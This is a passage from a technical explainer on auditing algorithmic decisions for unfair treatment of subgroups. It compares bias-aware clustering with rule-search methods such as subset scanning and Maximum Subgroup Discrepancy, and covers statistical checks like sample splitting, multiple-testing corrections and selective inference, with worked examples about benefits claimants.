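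The student grant audit used such a setting. Holstege and colleagues allowed 1,000 attempts so that the splitting would continue until the minimum size stopped it. They clustered about 171,700 students with a minimum size of 5,000, so there could be at most 34 final clusters, which would take at most 67 attempts. The high-risk labels can therefore have influenced those clusters only through the minimum size, which was chosen using the Calinski-Harabasz index calculated from those labels. An auditor can still learn a good deal by grouping people by their features and comparing outcomes afterwards. But at this setting the method is close to ordinary clustering, so the term "bias-aware" overstates what it does.

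### It misses groups that the features do not keep together

K-means puts the boundary between two clusters halfway between their centroids. Nothing in this rule aligns the boundary with the edge of a badly treated group, so it may cut through the middle of the group.

Imagine 1,000 claimants spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70, with age as the only feature. The program picks 40% of the 200 people in their forties and 10% of everybody else. The first split is at 45, which leaves half of the affected group on each side and gives both clusters a rate of 16%. The next two splits, at 32.5 and 57.5, produce these clusters:

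| Age | People | Of whom in their forties | Share picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 32.5 | 250 | 0 | 10% |
| 32.5 to 45 | 250 | 100 | 22% |
| 45 to 57.5 | 250 | 100 | 22% |
| 57.5 to 70 | 250 | 0 | 10% |

The splitting stops here because the minimum cluster size is 150. People in their forties face a rate 30 points higher than everyone else, but the two middle clusters each show a disparity of only 8 points (22% against 14%). A simple table of visits by ten-year age band would have shown the higher rate.

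Adding features can make this worse, because the affected people may differ from one another on the new features. If they are spread across every postcode and household type, and those features dominate the distances, each cluster may contain a similar proportion of affected people and have a similar visit rate.

A small disparity between clusters is therefore weak evidence that a system treats people evenly. The auditor can learn a little more by repeating the clustering with different features, scaling and starting centroids, and by checking simple tables of one or two features. But each extra search also increases the chance of finding a disparity that is only random variation.

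### From film fans to benefit claimants

Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya developed bias-aware clustering for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, articles or products, rather than for decisions about benefits or grants. They were concerned that developers tune these systems to mainstream tastes, so people with unusual preferences get poor recommendations. A company can't easily identify those people in advance, because a shared taste need not correspond to any demographic group.

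The tests of the method used one synthetic dataset and two real ones from different domains, with several recommendation algorithms. The method found groups with worse recommendations, and more severe disparities, than other clustering methods or arbitrary grouping of users did. The comparison with other clustering methods is stronger evidence for the method, because arbitrary groups are chosen without regard to taste and so will usually get recommendations of about average quality.

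Some of that success may not carry over to public services. A recommender learns the numbers that represent its users from their behaviour, so users with the same unusual taste are likely to end up close together. In a benefits file, how close two people are depends on which columns officials happened to record and how the auditor scaled them. *A bias detection tree approach for detecting disparities*, a later paper by the same researchers (Misztal-Radecka and Indurkhya, 2023), instead searches directly for combinations of attributes that go with unequal errors.

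### Comparing clustering methods in Amsterdam

In experiments for the City of Amsterdam, Selma Muhammad compared k-means with two other methods that could split the data, both of which look for areas where people are densely packed. *DBSCAN* joins people who have enough close neighbours into clusters and leaves isolated people out. *MeanShift* moves each person's position step by step towards the densest area nearby, and people whose positions end up in the same place form a cluster. Neither method requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, and both can find clusters with irregular shapes.

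One of the two real datasets was COMPAS, the data on reoffending. In each of the two synthetic datasets, Muhammad had planted pockets of errors inside larger groups with fewer errors. Unlike the pseudocode above, her version of the procedure included the errors among the features and chose the next cluster to split by comparing disparities in the classifier's performance rather than standard deviations.

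K-means found the largest disparity on three of the four datasets. It also did best on two other things the city wanted, handling large datasets and producing results that people can understand. Muhammad recommended it for these reasons but called the findings preliminary.

Her account of the synthetic data is harder to follow. She writes that the density-based methods did better than k-means on the synthetic datasets, but if k-means came first on three of the four datasets, it must have come first on at least one synthetic one. Perhaps she judged the methods by how well they recovered the planted pockets as well as by the size of the disparity. A density-based method would be better at recovering the pockets, for the same reason that k-means cut through the group of people in their forties.

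Algorithm Audit states that research has shown the k-means version works best for detecting bias in real-world data. The Amsterdam experiments support this, but two real datasets are too few to establish a general rule. The experiments' errors-as-features approach and their way of choosing clusters also differ from the current tool's.

### Is the largest disparity the best result?

Both the 2021 paper and the Amsterdam comparison treat a larger disparity as a sign of a better method. This makes some sense, because an organisation with limited time wants to find the worst-treated people first, and a method that finds a difference of 8 points when the true difference is 30 has performed poorly.

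But a method can also get a large disparity by making its clusters small. Suppose again that the program picks from 1,000 claimants by lottery, giving each a 20% chance. The highest selection rate in any cluster will typically be about 26% if a method divides the claimants into ten clusters of 100, and about 40% if it divides them into fifty clusters of 20. The method with smaller clusters seems to have found much worse treatment, although the lottery treats everyone alike. Giving the errors a heavy weight in the clustering also inflates the disparity.

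The size of a disparity also doesn't reflect how many people it affects. A difference of 40 percentage points for 20 people amounts to 8 extra visits, while a difference of 10 percentage points for 2,000 people amounts to 200. The people who review the results should judge which is worse, but ranking by disparity alone puts the group of 20 first regardless of their judgment.

Synthetic data allows a better measure, because the researcher knows who belongs to the planted group and can count how many of those people, and how many others, are in the reported clusters. In the example with ages, the two clusters at 22% contain all 200 people in their forties, but also 300 people whom the program treats no differently from the rest. The result is a useful hint about where to look, but it is misleading about who is affected.

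Real data have no such known answers to check against. A fair comparison would give every method the same minimum cluster size, measure the disparities in records that none of them had used, and report the number of people affected alongside the difference in rates. Neither the 2021 results nor the Amsterdam results show which method would do best in that comparison.

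## Other ways to search for disadvantaged subgroups

Bias-aware clustering groups people by similarity and compares outcomes afterwards, so it can split a badly treated group between clusters. The alternative is to search for the disparity directly, using a program that looks for the rule, such as "under 25 and renting", that best separates the people picked for a visit from everyone else. The people who meet a rule form a *subgroup*.

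A rule search needs no more sensitive data than clustering does, because its conditions can use any recorded feature. But a rule describes people who all share a few features, while a cluster can contain people who are alike on many features without all sharing any one of them.

### Why single features are not enough

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known argument for searching combinations of attributes. In its example, a population is split evenly between Black and white people, and between men and women within each race. A system selects all the Black men and white women, and nobody else. It looks fair when race and sex are checked separately, because it selects 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, even though it selects no Black women or white men.

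An auditor can't require equal outcomes for every possible set of people, because one such set is everyone the system got wrong, and its error rate is 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups with a simple description. They score each one by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. The benefits office's flagged cluster of 800 scores 0.08 × (0.30 − 0.0976) = 0.0162, while a group of 20 people who all got visits would score only 0.0018. Weighting by size keeps tiny groups with chance results from dominating the search, but it also lets a system pass while treating a small minority very badly.

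Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard computer science assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the worst subgroup. Ordinary prediction methods can still work well in practice, because a formula that predicts the system's decisions from people's attributes also picks out people whom the system treats differently. Their software, GerryFair, uses linear regression for this, and each of its subgroups consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold.

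### Subset scanning

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes a method of searching for the subgroup whose actual outcomes differ most from a model's predictions. A subgroup can include several values of a feature, such as "postcode A, C or F", so four features with five values each give (2⁵ − 1)⁴ = 923,521 possible subgroups.

The scan avoids checking every possible subgroup by working on one feature at a time. It keeps the conditions on the other features fixed and sorts the feature's values so that it only has to check about as many sets of values as there are values. It then moves to the next feature, and stops when no change improves the score. Because the scan can stop at a rule that beats similar rules but isn't the best overall, auditors repeat it from random starting points.

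The score measures how much better the subgroup's outcomes fit an adjusted risk than the model's original predictions. If the model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 people and the actual rate is 40%, the score is 10.5. With 10 people and the same rates, it is 1.0, so this score also depends on the subgroup's size.

Zhang and Neill tried the scan on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS. Among defendants with more than five prior offences, 72% reoffended, compared with a predicted 60%. Among those with none, 29% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. After adjusting for prior offences, Zhang and Neill found a group of 202 women charged with misdemeanours, of whom 21% reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. Few auditors would have thought to test this group. But it included only women with risk scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and such a scattered list may partly reflect noise. When Zhang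 and Neill held out half the data in tests on several datasets, the significant biases kept their direction but shrank.

The benefits office has no true outcomes to compare with predictions. It could still use the scan by using the overall visit rate as the prediction for every person and the visits as the outcomes.

Later methods make different comparisons or search in a different way. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) compares part of a protected group with similar people outside it. In 100 partly synthetic datasets, its scan recovered planted subgroups more accurately than GerryFair did. On the COMPAS data, the scan singled out Black men. Among those who did not reoffend, 44% of Black men had been labelled high risk, against 19% of other men. The figures for all Black defendants and everyone else were 42% and 20%, so the search added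 little to a plain comparison by race. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) look for gaps in error rates that remain after adjusting for how often the outcome occurs in each group. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) also searches for subgroups in which two populations' outcomes differ. An auditor who doesn't know people's ethnicity can't use such methods to compare ethnic groups.

*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) divides people step by step, splitting on a feature only if a statistical test finds that the model's errors differ along it. It can use numerical features such as age without first cutting them into bands. In simulations, both versions of the method had a satisfactory rate of false alarms. But a tree that tests one feature at a time would miss the example of Black men and white women, because neither race nor sex alone shows a difference.

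### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

*Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (MSD) uses a search that can prove it has found the best rule. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, define it as a distance between two sets of people, such as claimants the program picked and claimants it did not. For a rule S, the discrepancy is

|share of picked claimants who meet S − share of other claimants who meet S|.

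MSD is the largest discrepancy that any rule produces. The office's 800 young people in shared homes include 240 of the 976 claimants picked (24.6%) and 560 of the 9,024 not picked (6.2%), a discrepancy of 18.4 points. Their disparity, the difference between their visit rate and everyone else's, is 22 points. The software's documentation, HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, describes MSD as the gap between a subgroup and everyone outside it, which could be mistaken for the disparity. An auditor should calculate the two visit rates separately before reporting them.

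*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proved that MSD and the measure from Kearns and colleagues always rank subgroups in the same order, so MSD also favours larger groups. Dividing the earlier score of 0.0162 by the product of the shares of claimants picked and not picked (0.0976 × 0.9024) gives the same 18.4 points.

#### How the search works

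The search is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the choices are all-or-nothing. Each possible condition has a variable that is 1 if the rule includes it and 0 if not. Each person has a variable that is 1 if they belong to the subgroup and 0 if not. Constraints ensure that a person belongs exactly when they meet every condition in the rule. A solver looks for the largest discrepancy among subgroups above a minimum size, which was 10 people in the published tests. It can discard whole families of rules once it has shown that none of them beats the best one so far, so it doesn't have to try every rule.

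If the solver finishes, no allowed rule has a larger discrepancy in the data than the one it returns; clustering gives no such guarantee. But each rule can use only one value per feature, so if the office records the two postcodes separately, no single rule can describe exactly those 800 people. A subset scan could include both postcodes.

#### How many people it needs

The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, but the number of people needed for a given margin of error grows only in proportion to it. This is what Němeček and colleagues mean by *linear sample complexity*. For d yes-or-no attributes and N people in the smaller of the two sets, they show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD exceeds the measured one by no more than

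4 × √[(2d + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2N].

The benefits office has 51 yes-or-no columns (five age bands, 40 postcodes and six household types) and 976 picked claimants. At 95% probability, the margin is 93 percentage points, which is useless. Counting the 1,722 possible rules directly, instead of using the formula's general limit, reduces the margin to 31 points, which is still larger than the 18.4-point discrepancy. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error will usually be much smaller. Still, the required sample can be large from the start, even though it grows linearly.

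#### What the tests showed

Němeček and colleagues tested MSD on ten datasets from the US Census Bureau's 2018 survey. In five, they compared Californians with different outcomes, such as incomes above and below $50,000. In each of the other five, they compared the populations of two states. The comparison of Hawaii and Maine had 13,837 people and almost 5.8 billion possible subgroups. The solver found the best rule within ten minutes in all but 13 of 250 runs. Estimates of MSD stabilized with far fewer people than estimates of most other distance measures. One alternative, maximum mean discrepancy, needed about as few people, but it doesn't identify a subgroup. Two general-purpose rule learners found less extreme subgroups than the integer program did.

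None of these datasets contained an algorithm's decisions, so the tests show that the search works but not that it finds unfair treatment in practice. In the 2026 study, the integer program also found worse-off subgroups than GerryFair did, even among the weighted-total subgroups that GerryFair uses. An auditor relying on GerryFair could pass a system that has a subgroup over the chosen limit.

*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Python package for MSD. In the paper's invented example, every race and every age band has the same approval rate, and the package returns the rule "Race = Blue AND Age = 0-18". A reviewer can understand this rule immediately, whereas a cluster is described by a list of averages. The auditor has to choose which columns to search, and the rule can't include any others. The package also deletes incomplete rows, which would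 remove the office's claimants with no fixed address.

### A narrow group that clustering blurs

Suppose an office records five yes-or-no features for each of its 10,000 claimants. Three of the features always go together: half the claimants have children, get a child supplement and deal with the family team, and the other half have none of the three. In both halves, 20% of claimants are under 25 and 40% rent, with no link between age and renting. The program picks 40% of the 800 young renters and 10% of everyone else.

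The auditor uses k-modes with a minimum cluster size of 1,000. The best first split separates claimants with children from those without, because that removes mismatches on three features at once. The next splits separate renters from non-renters. The procedure then stops, because splitting by age would create clusters of 400 or 600 people.

| Group | People | Share picked inside | Share picked outside | Disparity |
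|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster: renters with children | 2,000 | 16% | 11.5% | +4.5 points |
| Cluster: renters without children | 2,000 | 16% | 11.5% | +4.5 points |
| Rule: under 25 and renting | 800 | 40% | 10% | +30 points |

A search for MSD returns the rule in the last row, which has a discrepancy of 20.3 points, compared with 17.7 for "under 25" and 13.3 for "renting". With a minimum cluster size of 400, clustering could have isolated the young renters, but only as two clusters, and the auditor would have had to notice that having children made no difference.

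### A broad profile that short rules miss

In another office, 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants are seasonal workers, but the office does not record which ones. It does record 15 yes-or-no signs of an unsettled life, such as a recent move, a temporary contract or a new bank account. A seasonal worker has a 70% chance of showing each sign, and any other claimant has a 30% chance, independently of the other signs. The program picks 40% of seasonal workers and 10% of everyone else.

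K-modes does well here. The best split puts everyone with at least eight signs in one cluster. The expected results are:

| Group | People | Of whom seasonal workers | Share picked inside | Share picked outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with one sign | 3,400 | 700 | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Rule with two signs | 1,300 | 490 | 21.3% | 11.8% |
| Rule with three signs | 586 | 343 | 27.6% | 12.1% |
| Cluster: eight or more signs | 1,400 | 950 | 30.4% | 10.2% |

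Each extra condition raises the visit rate but excludes more seasonal workers, because few of them have any given combination of signs. The best rules have a discrepancy of 9.5 points, while the cluster's is 21.5. The solver would correctly report that no rule has a larger discrepancy, which might reassure an auditor. GerryFair's subgroups could describe this cluster, since "at least eight of 15 signs" is a total with a threshold, but such formulas are harder to interpret than short rules.

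### Other clustering designs

Schäfer and Wiese's *ASDF-Dashboard* is meant to combine the strengths of both approaches. Users upload a dataset with a classifier's results, and the web application clusters the data and extracts patterns that describe the subgroups. Organisations with sensitive data can run it on their own computers. Readable patterns would help with the seasonal workers, although a short pattern may describe only some of the people in a cluster. The experimental results are in a separate 2022 paper, not on the website.

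*PEBAM* (Wilms, Sileno and Haned) keeps splitting clusters until each feature is either nearly constant or highly varied within a cluster, or until the cluster is small. It calls the resulting clusters profiles. On data about 1,000 German loan applicants, the most common result had 34 profiles, three of which showed a disparity against women. One of these profiles consisted of applicants with small savings who rented their homes and wanted car loans. In it, women were 36% of the applicants labelled bad risks and 25% of those labelled good. Wilms and colleagues suggest prejudice as the explanation. But an average profile has only about 29 people, so a gap like this can depend on two or three applicants.

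Sex was also one of the clustering features, so 23 of the 34 profiles contained only men or only women and could not be used to compare the sexes. The profiles were unstable too, as 100 runs with different starting points produced 47 different sets of clusters.

dos Santos and Comarela (2025), in *Group Fairness in Recommendation Systems*, looked for hidden groups among 300 users of MovieLens, a film-rating service, and 300 reviewers of Amazon books. They compared how unevenly three recommendation algorithms served groups based on age, activity, and gender or location with how unevenly they served clusters combining these features. The clusters showed the greatest unfairness in four of the six tests. However, the researchers had also tried k-means, and they chose the other clustering method, agglomerative clustering, because it showed more unfairness. By their own figures, the k-means clusters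 would not have come first in any of the six tests. The number of clusters mattered as well. For one algorithm on the Amazon data, using five clusters instead of four halved the measured unfairness. The study is therefore weak evidence that hidden groups fare worse than familiar ones.

### Choosing a search

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared clustering with a rule search on the same decisions. The closest studies compare rule searches with each other, or clusters with groups known in advance. Holstege and colleagues checked their clusters against supervised bias detection. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares subgroups that an algorithm found in medical images with subgroups defined by patient records, and reports that the algorithm's subgroups can expose systematic gaps in performance. The choice between clustering and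 a rule search therefore rests mainly on how the methods work.

An auditor with only a few categorical features should start with rules. The three features in the student grant data allow only 269 rules with one value per feature. A computer can check all of them in moments, and clustering the data would mainly risk obscuring which subgroup is disadvantaged. Clustering is more useful when many features overlap and no short description fits the affected people. An auditor who is unsure can run both, as long as later tests account for the extra searching.

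| Method | Data needed | Form of output | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-aware clustering | Features and a bias metric | Sets of similar people, described by averages or most common values | None that it finds the worst-treated group | Blurs a narrow group across larger clusters |
| MSD | Named categorical features and a yes-or-no outcome | One rule with one value per feature | No allowed rule has a larger discrepancy in the data, if the solver finishes | Misses broad profiles and gives little weight to small groups |
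| Subset scanning | Named categorical features, predictions and outcomes | One rule that can include several values per feature | None that the rule is the best, but simulations test its significance | Returns odd combinations that partly fit noise |
| GerryFair | Named features and decisions, plus true outcomes for error rates | A weighted total of features with a threshold | None that it finds the worst subgroup | Misses worse subgroups, and its formulas are hard to interpret |
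| FairTree | Features, predictions and outcomes | A tree of successive splits | Each split passes a significance test | Misses groups that differ only on a combination of features |

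## Testing whether a flagged cluster is real

Any of these searches will flag clusters even when the decisions are random, so the auditor next has to check each flagged cluster. A flag can mislead in three ways, and each needs a different check.

A *false discovery* is a flagged difference in outcomes that comes from chance or from the search and does not hold in the wider population. For the benefits office, that population is everyone the program might judge under the same rule, including next year's claimants. A *spurious cluster* is a grouping that reflects noise or the chosen settings and does not reappear in fresh data. The difference in visit rates may be real, but the auditor describes the wrong people. A *trivial flag* marks a real difference from which the reader learns very little. The gap may be tiny, or the test may only have confirmed that the program uses its inputs.

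### How outcomes leak into the clusters

An ordinary significance test assumes that the auditor chose the groups without looking at the outcomes. It produces a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true rates were equal. If the auditor used the outcomes to form the groups or to choose which group to test, the p-value will usually be too small. In a clustering audit, this can happen at four points.

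Bias-aware clustering uses the bias metric to choose which cluster to split next. This leaks only a little information about the metric into the clusters, because the features alone decide where each split falls. The leak disappears if the procedure goes on to try splitting every cluster.

Tuning can also produce spurious disparities. Holstege and colleagues chose the minimum cluster size with an index calculated from the bias metric, so they kept the candidate clustering whose outcomes differed most between clusters, given the number of clusters.

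Using the errors as a feature, as in the Amsterdam experiments, leaks much more information, since the clustering then groups people partly by whether the system was wrong about them.

The last source of false findings comes after the clustering, when the auditor reports only the most extreme cluster. In the earlier example of a lottery that gives each claimant a 20% chance of a visit, the highest visit rate among ten clusters of 100 claimants is typically about 26%, even if the outcomes weren't used to form the clusters. If the auditor tests the cluster furthest from the rest as though it were the only one, the result will be significant at the 5% level in roughly 40% of such audits.

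### Clustering on one part and testing on the other

The remedy is *sample splitting*. The auditor forms the clusters on one part of the data and tests them on held-out data:

1. Set aside a random part of the records, such as 20%, before any tuning.
2. Cluster the remaining records, and choose every setting using them alone.
3. Freeze the centroids, the scaling and the list of clusters to test.
4. Assign each held-out person to a cluster using only their features.
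5. Compare the outcomes in the held-out data once.

In the lottery, the cluster that reached 26% has an expected rate of 20% among held-out claimants, because the luck that raised its rate does not carry over to them.

The office's real flag should pass the test. If the auditor clusters 8,000 of the 10,000 claimants and holds out 2,000, about 160 of the held-out people will fall in the cluster of young people in shared homes. Suppose the program picked 48 of those 160 (30%) and 147 of the other 1,840 (8%). For a yes-or-no metric, Holstege and colleagues use Pearson's chi-squared test. With two groups, the test statistic is found by dividing the difference in rates by its standard error and squaring the result. Here the statistic is about 81, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

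Splitting the records makes the estimate less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 22-point disparity runs from about 15 to 29 points. If the auditor had named this group in advance and could use all 10,000 records, it would run from 19 to 25. Holding out half the records would give a margin of about 5 points either way, but would leave fewer records for forming the clusters.

The held-out data no longer provide an independent test once they influence a choice the auditor makes. If an auditor dislikes the result, changes the minimum cluster size and tests again on the same 2,000 people, the leak returns. It also returns if the errors are among the clustering features and the auditor uses them to assign the held-out people to clusters, because each person's outcome then helps determine their cluster. The auditor therefore has to leave the errors out of the distance calculation at that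 step.

The split should also keep linked records together. One home visit covers everyone at an address, so if two flatmates end up in different parts, the held-out data partly repeat what the clustering has already used. A random split can't show whether a disparity will last, because both parts come from the same year, with the same staff and the same mistakes in the records. Next year's visits would be a stronger test.

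If an office has too few records to split, the auditor can instead shuffle the visits among the claimants at random, repeat the whole search, including the tuning, and record the largest disparity it finds. Doing this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a disparity as large as the one in the original data. This method accounts for the search without holding out any claimants, but it only tests whether visits are related to the features at all.

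### Several clusters give several chances of a false flag

Testing more clusters raises the chance of a false flag, even on held-out data. If the program treats everyone alike and the auditor runs five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five clusters and a permitted rate of 5%, each cluster has to pass at the 1% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of any false flag would fall to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In a real audit they are not quite independent, because each cluster is part of the comparison group for all the others, but the correction keeps the chance at or below 5% under any form of dependence. With only two clusters there is one comparison, so no correction is needed.

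A stricter significance level makes real disparities easier to miss. Suppose the held-out data contain a cluster of 200 people with a true visit rate of 14%, and 1,800 others with a rate of 8%. A test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 77% of the time, compared with about 60% at the 1% level.

A correction for multiple testing has to count the tests the auditor decided not to report. Three versions of the clustering with five clusters each make 15 tests. Without a correction, 15 independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false flag. It is better to choose one version before looking at the held-out outcomes.

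### What the simulations found

The original bias-aware method did not include a detailed procedure for testing its clusters. Holstege and colleagues added sample splitting and the Bonferroni correction, and checked both on synthetic data.

Each simulated dataset had 1,000 people in five equal groups, with two features per person. The groups had different average features, but their ranges overlapped. In one scenario, everyone's bias metric came from the same distribution, so any flagged cluster would be a false positive. In the other, the average bias metric rose in equal steps from −1 to 1 across the groups, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times.

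When everyone's metric came from the same distribution, the false differences found in the data used to form the clusters disappeared in the held-out data. Holstege and colleagues attribute these false differences to the method selecting clusters that maximise the difference in the metric. However, the splits use only the features, so much of the effect probably comes from picking out the most extreme cluster afterwards. When the groups really did differ, the difference still appeared in the held-out data, though slightly less often.

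Without the correction, much more than 5% of runs had at least one false flag, even on held-out data. The correction kept that share within 5%, but the tests detected real differences less often.

These results support using both steps, but they don't show how well the whole procedure would detect disparities in a benefits file. The planted differences were large, with the highest and lowest groups two standard deviations apart. For a yes-or-no metric with an average of 10%, that gap would be 60 percentage points. The metric also followed a bell curve, whereas most inspection data consist of many zeros and a few ones. Holstege and colleagues call their data relatively simple. They leave open what happens when the metric has a more complicated relationship to the clusters, or when there are few people relative to the number of features.

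Anyone repeating the method of Holstege and colleagues should follow the paper's appendix. The conference version mentions a bootstrapped null distribution, a comparison built by resampling the data. The appendix instead describes the chi-squared test for yes-or-no metrics and a t-test, which compares two averages, for continuous ones.

### A significant difference can be trivial

Suppose the office's program picks 9% of claimants under 45 and 8% of older claimants, and clustering splits them at exactly that age. With 1,000 held-out people in each cluster, the difference is 0.8 times its standard error, which is far from significant. With 100,000 in each, it is 8 times its standard error and the p-value is below one in a trillion, even though the program is the same. In the student grant audit, a gap of just under two points was highly significant because the sample was large.

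A gap of one percentage point may still matter, since it amounts to 1,000 extra visits among 100,000 people. But the auditor learns that from the size of the gap and the number of people, not from the p-value.

The test is even less informative when the program computes its decision from the same features that formed the clusters. Clusters differ in these features by construction, so if the program uses age, postcode and household type, selection rates will almost always differ between clusters too. They would be equal only by coincidence, such as when one cluster's extra visits for youth exactly offset another's extra visits for shared homes. With enough data, nearly every cluster will be significant, and the auditor can conclude only that the rule uses its inputs, which is already clear from reading the rule.

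The office's 22-point disparity is still worth reporting because it is large and shows which combination of inputs leads to most of the visits. The auditor should give those reasons rather than cite a test that almost any cluster would have passed.

An auditor can make the test more informative by checking whether the disparity exceeds a tolerance, such as five points, rather than whether it differs from zero. People who know the service should choose the tolerance before anyone sees the results.

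### What a permutation test answers

Holstege and colleagues propose a permutation test for cases where a model's predictions differ between clusters but the true outcomes do not. In their coin-toss simulations, it did not flag the clusters that an ordinary t-test often flagged.

The auditor shuffles the true outcomes among the people in the data, which breaks any link between outcomes and features. The auditor then refits the model to the shuffled outcomes and records how much its predictions differ between clusters. Without refitting, the predictions would stay the same. Repeating this 1,000 times gives the range of differences that the model produces when outcomes are unrelated to features. The difference in the original data is significant only if it is unusually large compared with that range.

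The t-test shows whether the clusters receive different predictions, while the permutation test checks whether those differences reflect a real pattern in the outcomes. A model trained on past visits might, by chance, pick 15% of people in one postcode for visits and 10% elsewhere, even though misreporting is equally common everywhere. If shuffled outcomes often produce gaps of five points, the permutation test will find nothing unusual. People in that postcode would still get more visits for no good reason, so an auditor who dismissed the flag because of this result would overlook arbitrary treatment.

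Holstege and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who may not be interested in differences that would appear even if the features carried no information about the outcome. Ignoring those differences is reasonable when judging a model's quality, but the ordinary comparison is usually better for judging what happens to people. A significant permutation test doesn't prove unfairness, because a model that has correctly learned that misreporting is more common in one cluster will also produce a significant result.

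In many audits, auditors cannot run the test because it needs true outcomes and a model they can refit. The benefits office has no complete set of outcomes, and if an official wrote the selection rule by hand, there is also no model to refit.

### Testing the features that formed the clusters

Testing whether the members of a flagged cluster are "significantly younger" than everyone else is circular. The algorithm grouped people by similarity in age, so the clusters were bound to differ in age.

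In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 observations from a single distribution. They clustered each dataset into three groups and used an ordinary test to check whether two of the groups had different averages. The test gave significant results far too often, although no real groups existed.

Sample splitting does not solve this problem. Suppose the office's claimants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70, and clustering on one part of the data puts the boundary at 45. The auditor then assigns 200 held-out people to the two clusters by age. The average age is about 32.5 in the younger cluster and 57.5 in the older one. This gap is more than 20 times its standard error, but it results from dividing people at 45 and is not evidence of two distinct groups. Gao and colleagues found the same problem when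 they assigned held-out observations to clusters by their nearest neighbours.

Splitting does work for the bias metric, because the auditor assigns held-out people to clusters by their features, without using their outcomes. If the program ran a lottery, someone's age and postcode would not predict whether they got a visit, so the frozen clusters would have equal expected rates. This fails if a feature is almost a copy of the outcome. For example, an auditor who clusters on the program's risk score will find different selection rates in the held-out data simply because the score determines the selection.

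#### Methods that account for the clustering

Gao and colleagues proposed a valid test for features based on *selective inference*, which accounts for how the data led to the question. The test is restricted to datasets that would have produced the same two clusters, and calculates how often the clusters' averages would differ this much by chance. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have formed the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares the gap of 4 only with other gaps of at least 2.8, which makes it much less unusual.

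The exact version assumes that the features follow a bell curve with a known spread, but the categories in a benefits file do not. Later work includes a version for k-means by Chen and Witten, cited in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025), and *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), which deals with features whose spread and correlations are unknown. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends the approach to the steps around the clustering. In one of its examples, which uses customers' spending on sweets, an ordinary test indicated a difference between two clusters that did not meaningfully differ.

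The errors these methods correct can be large. In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025), a study of forecast accuracy, a test that took the k-means clusters as given rejected a true hypothesis in 82% to 100% of simulations. When k-means had split a real group in two, that test found a difference between the halves in at least 99% of cases, while two selective tests did so in 4.7% and 9.2%. Splitting the data worked well in this study because the same units appeared in many time periods. The split-sample test formed clusters from early periods and compared the same units in later ones, so it didn't need the test data to assign units to clusters.

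Another approach is to split each value instead of the list of people. *Data fission* and *data thinning* add noise to turn each observation into two independent parts, one for clustering and one for testing. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2024), in *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning*, showed why this tends to fail after clustering. The noise has to match the spread within each true group, but an analyst who doesn't know the groups can only measure the spread of the whole population.

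Suppose a population has two equal groups with average ages of 30 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is 25 within each group but 250 overall. If the noise is based on the overall variance, the formula of Hivert and colleagues gives the two parts of each value a covariance of 25 − 250 = −225 within each group, but independence requires zero. If the algorithm then cuts one of the groups in half, the test can report a difference between the halves that does not exist. Avoiding this would require already knowing the groups that the algorithm is meant to find. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) presents a new way to divide each value in count data with many zeros, which earlier methods did not cover. The method was developed with gene measurements in mind.

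An auditor can usually avoid all of this by describing the features without testing them. A reviewer can use "average age 25, compared with 47 for everyone else" without a p-value. The disparity in outcomes still needs a test.

### Checking whether the cluster reappears

A held-out test can confirm a disparity in a badly drawn cluster. In the earlier example of people in their forties, the two clusters that each contained half of the group would show a raised visit rate in new data, even though 60% of the people in them faced no extra risk.

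To check whether a flagged cluster is spurious, the auditor can repeat the clustering on random samples of the original records and see whether the cluster reappears. A simple measure of agreement is the *Jaccard index*, the number of people in both clusters divided by the number in either. If the original cluster has 800 people, the closest match in a new run has 900, and they share 700, the index is 700 ÷ (800 + 900 − 700) = 0.7. An index that stays close to 1 means the same people keep being grouped together. If the index varies widely, the auditor should not describe the cluster as a distinct group.

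The auditor should also vary the choices that have no single right answer, such as the minimum size, the scaling, the starting centroids and the list of features. The unstable profiles of German loan applicants in the study by Wilms and colleagues show how much the clusters can depend on the starting centroids alone. It helps to record how often each person appears in the flagged cluster across runs. If 600 of the 800 appear in nearly every run and the rest only in some, the auditor can describe the 600 with more confidence.

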